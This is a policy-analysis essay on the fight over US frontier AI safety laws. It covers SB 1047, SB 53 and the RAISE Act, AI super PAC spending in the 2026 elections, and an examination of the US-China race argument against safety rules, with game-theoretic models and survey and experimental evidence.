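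| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as finally agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
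| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Much of the industry stayed hostile to SB 53 even after the cuts to the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an employers' association, opposed it as it had opposed SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade association, softened their position and asked for further amendments. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. A large developer earns $1 million in minutes, so the direct cost does not explain this complaint well. The associations may have been thinking about the next bill, or about lawsuits that could use the published documents as evidence.

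They also objected that SB 53 spared small developers, which could build dangerous models too. This objection is hard to reconcile with the argument that SB 1047 would ruin start-ups. Large companies would gain if their smaller rivals had to bear the same costs. But the trade associations had made the same objection in 2024, and Newsom's expert working group agreed with them, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model.

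In 2024 and 2025, industry groups fought four large legislative battles over frontier AI in the United States. They stopped SB 1047, weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and lost in Congress, where the Senate refused to ban state AI laws. One clear victory in four is a modest record, but four cases are too few to give a meaningful success rate. The count also omits any bills that lawmakers never wrote because they expected a fight. If the experts interviewed in 2024 were right about agenda-setting, some of the industry's most valuable victories may have come from keeping such bills from being written.

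### Leading the Future, Public First and the 2026 elections

Experts in only four of the 17 interviews in 2024 identified donations as an important method, though another expert expected them to become one. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million to spend. Super PACs may not give money to candidates but can pay for advertising for or against them. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of the largest donors. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the network aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules. The network also wanted a single national framework to override state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan,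 2026).

The strategy came from Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake raised a very large fund, used part of it to promote friendly candidates in both parties, and spent heavily against a few opponents. Much of such a fund's power comes from the threat of spending. A network with $100 million can pay for only ten $10 million campaigns, but any of the 535 members of Congress might worry about being a target.

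Public First, a rival network, started a few months later and called for tighter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

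The result looks like a victory for Leading the Future, although the losing side spent nearly twice as much. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network kept one supporter of regulation out of Congress but improved another's chances of getting in. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other legislators may still have concluded that writing an AI bill can bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

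Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That explanation fits the timing, but the network might also have been saving money to influence the next Congress. Leading the Future did not explain its decision. It had also passed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and outsiders could not easily see where that money ended up. A watchdog group alleged that this use of the companies broke disclosure rules.

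The most the network spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a *Fortune* tally reported by Stan. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. In October, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

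### Why wins and losses say little about money

A super PAC can spend small sums on candidates who are sure to win, which raises its success rate without changing any results. Fairshake's spokesman claimed that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. That is a success rate of 91 per cent overall (84 of 92 races) and 56 per cent in competitive races. Spending in safe seats may still buy goodwill. White (2026) found in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that crypto super PACs spent almost identical sums, about $150,000 each, on 26 seats.

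Losses are just as hard to interpret. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that, the day after the election, the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from crypto, so the count doesn't show how effective AI money was on its own. Democrats also did well everywhere that year, and a Republican who lost by three points with the industry's help might have lost by five without it.

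Sherrod Brown's Senate races in 2024 and 2026 show how hard it is to measure the effect of political spending. Fairshake, a crypto industry group, spent heavily against the Ohio Democrat in 2024 and took credit when he lost his seat. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, and he won. National politics and his Republican opponent had changed between the two races, so neither result isolates the effect of the money.

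To measure how super PAC spending affects a race, researchers would need to know how the race would have gone without it. They could compare similar districts, but super PACs don't pick districts at random. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because when it works best, a legislator drops a bill and no money is spent. Researchers could usefully follow legislators who had supported AI bills before August 2025 and check whether those facing difficult primaries became quieter about AI than those in safe seats.

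*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. But a candidate who won on electricity prices has no particular mandate to make developers test their models, even if the industry spent money against that candidate.

### Why similar companies took different sides

Commercial stakes alone don't determine a company's position on AI safety rules, since OpenAI and Anthropic have similar stakes but have often disagreed. Both companies sell access to frontier models that they keep on their own servers, depend on frequent releases, and have had to raise enormous sums from investors. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, while Anthropic gave SB 1047 qualified support and endorsed SB 53. In 2025, OpenAI also favoured federal preemption of state laws, which Anthropic opposed.

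Company leaders' beliefs may help explain which companies fight safety rules. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Musk had warned about AI for years before he endorsed SB 1047, apparently against his own company's interest. But if he argued against the federal order, which was much milder than SB 1047, in his May 2026 call to Trump, then his larger investment in AI or his alliance with Trump had probably come to outweigh his earlier fears.

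Money explains other parts of the pattern well. Meta had the most to lose from liability for models it gave away, and it fought SB 1047. Even Anthropic asked for a weaker version of that bill, and it most firmly supported SB 53, which cost it much less. Financial stakes may limit how strict a rule any developer will accept, while its leaders' convictions and political ties may shape how it responds to milder rules.

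Critics suspect that Anthropic supports rules as a business strategy, and some say it wants regulation to keep out smaller competitors. SB 53 is poorly suited to that, because its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous accounts add that Google, Meta and OpenAI would not have fought SB 1047 if it had been a plot by the largest companies.

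A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's letter in support of SB 53 fits this description closely. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and that without such a law developers might cut back on safety to compete.

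But the same letter named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices. They could have met the new duties almost as cheaply as Anthropic and would have gained the same protection against careless rivals. If that were enough to win a company's support, OpenAI should have welcomed SB 53 too. Anthropic might gain more than the others because it presents itself to customers as the safer choice, and a public fight over regulation draws attention to that difference.

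Under the definition of regulatory capture that Wei and colleagues use, a company's self-interested support for a safety law counts as capture only if the resulting rule harms the public. A company that fears being undercut by careless rivals has a selfish reason to want a safety law, and the public may benefit from the same law.

Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if it had to take a position on a rule that would hurt its business more than its competitors', such as a long mandatory delay for the kind of model it was about to release. SB 53 was not such a rule, since Anthropic was already publishing most of what the law requires.

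## How does rivalry with China become an argument against safety rules?

Developers have a financial reason to fight safety rules. Rivalry with China gives senators with no stake in the industry a reason to vote against them too, because a rule that costs companies money can be presented as a national loss. Technology companies were using this argument years before ChatGPT, against rules unrelated to catastrophic risk.

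### From China's AI plan to the American one

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In April 2018, testifying in the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg argued that if the law held back American work on facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which contained the same argument about antitrust law: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

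Others made similar arguments, as the AI Now Institute has documented. In 2021 a trade association representing Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills endangered national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to groups funded by or linked to big technology companies. President Biden rejected this reasoning in a July 2021 order, which stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

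Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, extended the argument to AI rules in general. In an interview quoted in the 2023 newsletter essay *Regulate or Compete?*, he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", and added that China was not stopping things because of regulation. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

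The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. A week later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The order was a weak example of regulation holding companies back, since it had required little more than reports.

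In Paris that February, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and he cautioned European governments against working with them. The speech therefore supports both the economic and the rivalry explanations of the backlash.

In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan, OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security and described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." By Transformer's count, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. Google also cited global competition when it asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models.

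The Trump administration adopted much of this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It recommends removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI rules, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

### Would a lead be decisive?

As an argument against safety rules, the case rests on four premises:

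1. A lead in AI is decisive, so the country that gets there first gains lasting power over the other.
2. A lead lasts long enough to be worth protecting.
3. Safety rules would slow American developers enough to lose it.
4. China will not hold back if the United States does.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts that AI matters to national security and asks whether dropping safety rules would improve that security.

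People who believe that a country could gain a decisive lead in AI usually base this on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Some of Biden's officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If each improvement speeds up the next, a country a few months ahead could pull away. Without that feedback, a few months' lead would matter about as much in AI as in any other important technology.

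Trump's advisers have defined victory differently. Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology. Winning in Sacks's sense depends on market share. American companies might lose some sales because of a safety rule, but they could win customers back later, so a short delay would be far less dangerous than in a race to AGI.

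The United States would need more than a large lead in AI to gain a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven challenges for an American government project to dominate AI. The project would have to stay ahead, overcome technical limits, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, keep control of its own systems, convert better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, it would have about a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI, and others might give better odds.

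### How long does a lead last?

Abiri's main objection is that advantages in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

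Gaps in test scores can mislead, however. The gap between two models shrinks as both approach full marks, even if one reached that level long before the other. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by combining many tests and measuring how long Chinese models take to catch up. It found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In November 2026 Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) gave a headline estimate of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

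The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and which include many leading Chinese models. The open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out. Abiri's figures stop a month later, so they describe the period most favourable to his case.

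A steady lag of about seven months can support either side. American developers have led since 2023, but Chinese developers have matched each American advance within 14 months, so no capability has stayed exclusive for long. The first premise holds only if a capability stays exclusive or the leader can do something irreversible in those few months.

The American lead in computing power is larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but called the lead fragile. A duty to test models for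 dangerous capabilities would not affect any of the domestic threats Carnegie named: grid capacity, building permits and political opposition.

### Would safety rules use up the lead?

A safety rule can delay the release of a finished model or slow the research that produces the next one. A release delay shortens the lead by a fixed amount. If American models are seven months ahead, a 30-day wait leaves them about six months ahead in the market, and repeating the wait for the next model doesn't reduce the lead further. During the wait, the developer can still use the new model for its own research. Chinese developers who depend on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) would also have to wait, because they can't query a model that hasn't been released.

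Slower research is more serious because the loss accumulates. Suppose the two countries would otherwise progress at the same speed, the United States is L months ahead, and rules reduce American speed by a fraction x. The lead then shrinks by x months every month and disappears after L/x months. The results for a seven-month lead are as follows.

| Cut in American research speed | Time until the lead is gone |
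|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 350 months, or 29 years |
| 10 per cent | 70 months, or nearly 6 years |
| 25 per cent | 28 months |
| 50 per cent | 14 months |

A published safety plan that occupies ten employees belongs at or above the top of this table, while a strict cap on the computing power developers can use for research could belong near the bottom. So the third premise is plausible for some proposals, but not for the transparency laws that California and New York passed.

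Parrack thinks the United States could slow down substantially without falling behind China. By his estimate, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in computing because researchers cannot split every problem into parts to work on simultaneously. A laboratory 1.9 times as fast could give up 47 per cent of its speed and still keep pace.

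The American lead over China in AI has not grown steadily since 2023, even though the United States has an advantage in computing that should speed up its research. The likely reason is that followers can copy American work. They read published research, hire experienced staff and distil American models, so they don't have to repeat every failed experiment. This weakens the case that the United States could slow down without losing any of its lead. But it also weakens the argument that safety rules would let China take the lead, since a country that catches up by copying will slow down when the leader does. To overtake, China would have to do more of the difficult frontier work itself.

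Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. In Britain, financial companies that tested products in a "sandbox" under the regulator's supervision received approval 40 per cent faster than usual. Those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms.

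These comparisons are weaker than they look. British companies had to apply to enter the sandbox, and those admitted may have been more attractive to investors anyway. Faster drug reviews still take longer than no review. The examples do support the claim that a regulator's staffing and procedures greatly affect delay. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms added over $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

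### Would China hold back?

Sacks said China would "obviously not" accept limits like Biden's. Yet China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, and Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot to pass. But Beijing also removed a general licensing requirement from the draft of those rules, and Abiri takes this as a sign that Chinese officials, too, trim regulation to help their companies compete.

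Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy, which concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The companies' modest spending may reflect a shortage of chips and money more than a lack of ambition, and it could rise if the shortage eased.

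In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left competition over technology unresolved. The agreement counts against the claim that China will never cooperate on AI safety, though the channel does not limit what either country may build.

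American policy may affect what China does. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed out that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. Given the uncertainty about what China will do, Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States wants to slow down, it should also try to get China to show matching restraint.

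### The best case for the argument

American law does not bind Chinese developers, so a careful defender of the China argument can object to some safety rules without claiming that all of them are dangerous. If a rule delays American companies and a Chinese company with weaker precautions builds a dangerous system first, the rule has increased the danger it was meant to reduce. Anthropic, which supports some safety laws, describes a possible 2028 in which China has caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression.

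Past lags may also be a poor guide. If AI systems do more and more AI research, seven months could soon bring as much progress as several years once did. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over American technology controls. Legislatures can take years to correct a mistake, so if progress did speed up this much, a rule that seemed to do little harm when it passed might do serious harm before anyone could repeal it.

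Suppose a safety rule lowers the probability of a catastrophic accident by *a* and raises the probability that China takes a decisive lead by *b*. If the accident would do harm *A* and the Chinese lead would do harm *D*, the rule is worth having when *a* × *A* > *b* × *D*. Someone who thinks a decisive Chinese lead would be ten times as bad as an accident should accept a rule that cuts accident risk by two percentage points only if it raises the chance of that lead by less than 0.2 points.

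Even so, a large D gives no reason to oppose a rule that lowers b or leaves it unchanged. Better protection of model weights would lower b, and a duty to publish a safety plan would barely change it. The argument is strongest against American rules that would slow research substantially for years while China accepts nothing similar. SB 53 and the RAISE Act drew opposition even though they were much milder than that.

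### A two-country game

Game theory can show why two countries might drop their safety rules even though both would be better off keeping them. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to keep its rules without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. In the last column, both countries lose 2 points whenever either drops its rules, because an AI accident in one country could harm both.

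| Choices | Without accident risk | With shared accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep rules | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States drops them | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Only China drops them | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Both drop rules | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without accident risk, each country does better by dropping its safety rules, whatever the other does. If China keeps its rules, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If China drops its rules, the United States gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping them. China's payoffs are the same, so both countries drop their rules and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who cite rivalry with China as a reason to oppose safety rules assume that it applies.

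With shared accident risk, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If China keeps its rules, the United States now gets 3 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them, so mutual restraint is stable. If China drops its rules, the United States gets 0 by dropping its own and −1 by keeping them, so a mutual race is also stable. If p is the probability that China keeps its rules, the United States has an expected payoff of 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, if it keeps its own rules and 2p if it drops them. Keeping them is better when p is above one half.

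In this version of the game, inspections and talks are useful because they can raise p. Claims that China will never hold back lower p and can help bring about a race. Any penalty above 1 point makes mutual restraint stable. But however large the penalty, a country still does better to drop its rules once its rival has, because the damage is the same whether one country races or both do. That would change if two racing countries caused more accidents than one. With a penalty of 4 when both race and 2 when only one does, a country would do better to keep its rules even if its rival had dropped them.

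Real policy is more complicated, since countries choose among many rules, can change their minds, and may not agree on how likely an accident is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a richer model in which teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

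If two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower's chance of winning without a disaster is then roughly s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore overtake when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, that limit is 0.3, and the chance of disaster at the limit is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

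Both sides of the debate can use this result. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, which supports efforts to keep China behind, but more enmity makes the leader less careful, which is a reason to worry about speeches that treat a Chinese success as the end of freedom. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams increases the danger, and that the danger generally rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In the model, though, a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions, so removing precautions to protect the American lead gives up that benefit.

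### When rivalry produces rules

Fear of China has also led American officials to impose costly restrictions on their own companies. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Schmidt, recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia expected later restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025. Export controls govern who may buy chips, not how developers test models, so they are not AI safety regulation in the sense used here. But they show that officials who take the rivalry seriously don't always want less regulation.

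Companies disagree about these export controls, but both sides cite the race with China. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for tighter controls in July 2026, warning that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by distilling American models without permission. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks similarly preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips rather than Chinese ones.

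Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of talking about winning the race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. By December, chip controls were advancing in Congress, and Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, urged lawmakers to go further. Abiri doubts that controls preserve a lead for long, because DeepSeek trained a competitive model on restricted chips. The persistent gap in computing power suggests that the controls may still have some effect, although China would probably have had less money to spend on chips anyway.

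Securing model weights improves safety and also helps the United States compete with China. Parrack argues that the American lead is illusory if China can steal the weights or copy the methods behind them, and that laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state without help. A rule requiring better protection would cost developers money and might slow some research, but it would also help protect that lead.

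Government testing can appeal to both supporters and opponents of safety rules for similar reasons. In their 2025 submissions to the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that federal agencies learn to assess powerful models quickly and share classified intelligence about threats. Fear of foreign misuse can even justify drastic intervention, as when the government took two leading American models offline for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

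### Do companies believe it?

Some evidence suggests that companies use the China argument because it works. They have used it against antitrust law, privacy law, copyright and AI safety bills, each time reaching a conclusion that suited their business. Two years before his 2018 testimony, Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

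Some of the people who warn about the race have also profited from it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Congress that the country quickest to put AI into its weapons would win, and his company received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake. He then started an investment fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in energy, chips and data centres. This doesn't prove that either man was insincere, since people often invest in what they believe.

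Transformer also has a stake in the debate. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, focuses partly on catastrophic risks and has supported research groups that shaped Biden's policy. The article acknowledges this connection and accepts that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it.

The best evidence of sincere fear comes from people who made sacrifices or had no obvious commercial motive. Jason Matheny studied existential risk at Oxford before he joined the government, where he helped develop the 2022 chip controls, which hurt a powerful American industry. Anthropic has also been fairly consistent, supporting both tighter export controls and some safety laws. But chip controls restrain its Chinese competitors and do its own business little harm, so its support for them is weaker evidence of its motives.

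Parrack recounts that in September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development of frontier AI after a series of incidents with AI agents. Anyone certain that a short delay would hand China a decisive victory could hardly have joined them. The three men may have changed their minds because of the incidents, or they may never have been that certain. Leading companies might also welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone and preserved their position.

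Companies that sincerely fear China should want to protect their model weights, yet most of the companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House scored zero on weight security. To satisfy opponents of SB 53, California lawmakers also narrowed the bill's requirement to report stolen weights. A company might fear Chinese spies and still be unwilling to pay to keep them out, especially if its competitors did not have to. But many developers were evidently more willing to cite China when opposing a rule than to accept a burden to guard against Chinese spying.

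## Does the China argument persuade legislators and voters?

The China argument can weaken a safety rule if legislators or voters believe it, even if the companies that use it don't. Experiments on both groups offer little evidence that it persuades people more than arguments about harm do. Polls are harder to interpret because the answers depend heavily on what a question asks people to give up.

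### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

In late 2021, two political scientists at Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the experiment, in which more than 7,300 offices each received one of six emails at random. Some emails told a story about AI, others offered facts, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The emails also emphasised either economic and international competition or ethics. One story was about the growing contest between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

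Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator's office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Emails with facts raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control email, and those with stories raised it by 34 per cent. To the researchers' surprise, emails about competition drew no more interest than emails about ethics, regardless of the legislator's party.

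A click shows only that a legislator or an aide was curious. Someone who opened the story about China may have wanted to speed AI up, restrict it, or just learn more. The increases are also relative, so if 50 offices in every 1,000 had responded to the control email, a rise of 34 per cent would bring the number to 67. The emails invited legislators to a webinar and did not ask them to oppose a safety rule. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that talk of China draws unusual attention from legislators, but it is almost no help in predicting how they would vote.

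Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, came closer to measuring votes. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills, with four of 16 bills picked at random for each member, to see how the information changed their positions. Researchers could test the China argument the same way, by briefing some members on a frontier safety bill with the warning about China and others without it, then comparing their votes.

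A 2025 dispute in Congress offers a rougher test. Senator Ted Cruz, who has argued that regulation could cost the United States its technological lead, tried to attach a ten-year ban on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, defeated the proposal, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Blackburn said that until Congress passed its own rules, states had to be free to protect children and Tennessee's creative workers. Neither concern has much to do with which country leads in AI, so Blackburn's position fits the prediction that rivalry matters less on such subjects, but it is weaker evidence about rules for frontier models.

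President Trump accepted the China argument, at least in public, when he shelved the May 2026 order on testing frontier models, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that he signed a pared-down version two weeks later. If rivalry with China was his real reason, it shortened the testing period but did not stop the tests.

Local officials became more supportive of AI regulation while the rivalry with China was growing. In a national survey of these officials, support rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023. It rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. However, the officials had more than frontier models in mind. Four-fifths favoured stricter data privacy rules and 76 per cent favoured retraining for workers, neither of which would delay the release of a powerful model.

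### What Congress tweeted about

Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers behind the email experiment, also studied how members of Congress talked about AI before the backlash. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he collected 1,477 tweets about AI that members posted from 2017 to 2019 and 4.9 million tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI. He searched both sets for words associated with economic innovation, ethics or international competition.

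Competition came up in about 13 per cent of Congress's AI tweets but only 4 per cent of the public's. Its share of Congress's AI tweets rose from almost nothing in 2017 to about a quarter by the end of 2019. The share mentioning ethics rose faster, from almost nothing to about half, and overtook the share mentioning innovation. In those years, at least, members' attention to China did not keep them from discussing harm.

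Schiff also tested whether the public led Congress. In a week when the public tweeted unusually often about AI (one standard deviation above the average), members of Congress posted about 22 per cent more AI tweets than normal. The corresponding rise was 20 per cent for innovation, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition. The ethics and competition results were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them. Schiff suggests that members may take their views on international competition from military and foreign policy experts.

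That fits the history of the argument, which spread through defence circles and company testimony well before most voters had an opinion on AI. But the study tracks what people say, and a member who tweets about China may still vote for a safety rule. People who use the hashtag #AI are also more interested in the technology than most voters. And when Congress and the public discuss the same subject in the same week, both may be reacting to the same news.

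### Experiments on the public

The best-known experiment on the arms-race argument predates ChatGPT. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles.

- A nationalist article quoted a senior security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
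- An article about risk quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant losing some American advantages.

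The nationalist article had no detectable effect on either answer. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, only the article about risk changed opinions, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. People also didn't see the two policies as opposites, since their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

This is evidence that a short message about China doesn't easily make people want to race. But the experiment may understate the effect, because its introduction had already told everyone, including the control group, about the arms race. The statements were also about military spending and cooperation, and a voter could want more of both without having an opinion on testing commercial models.

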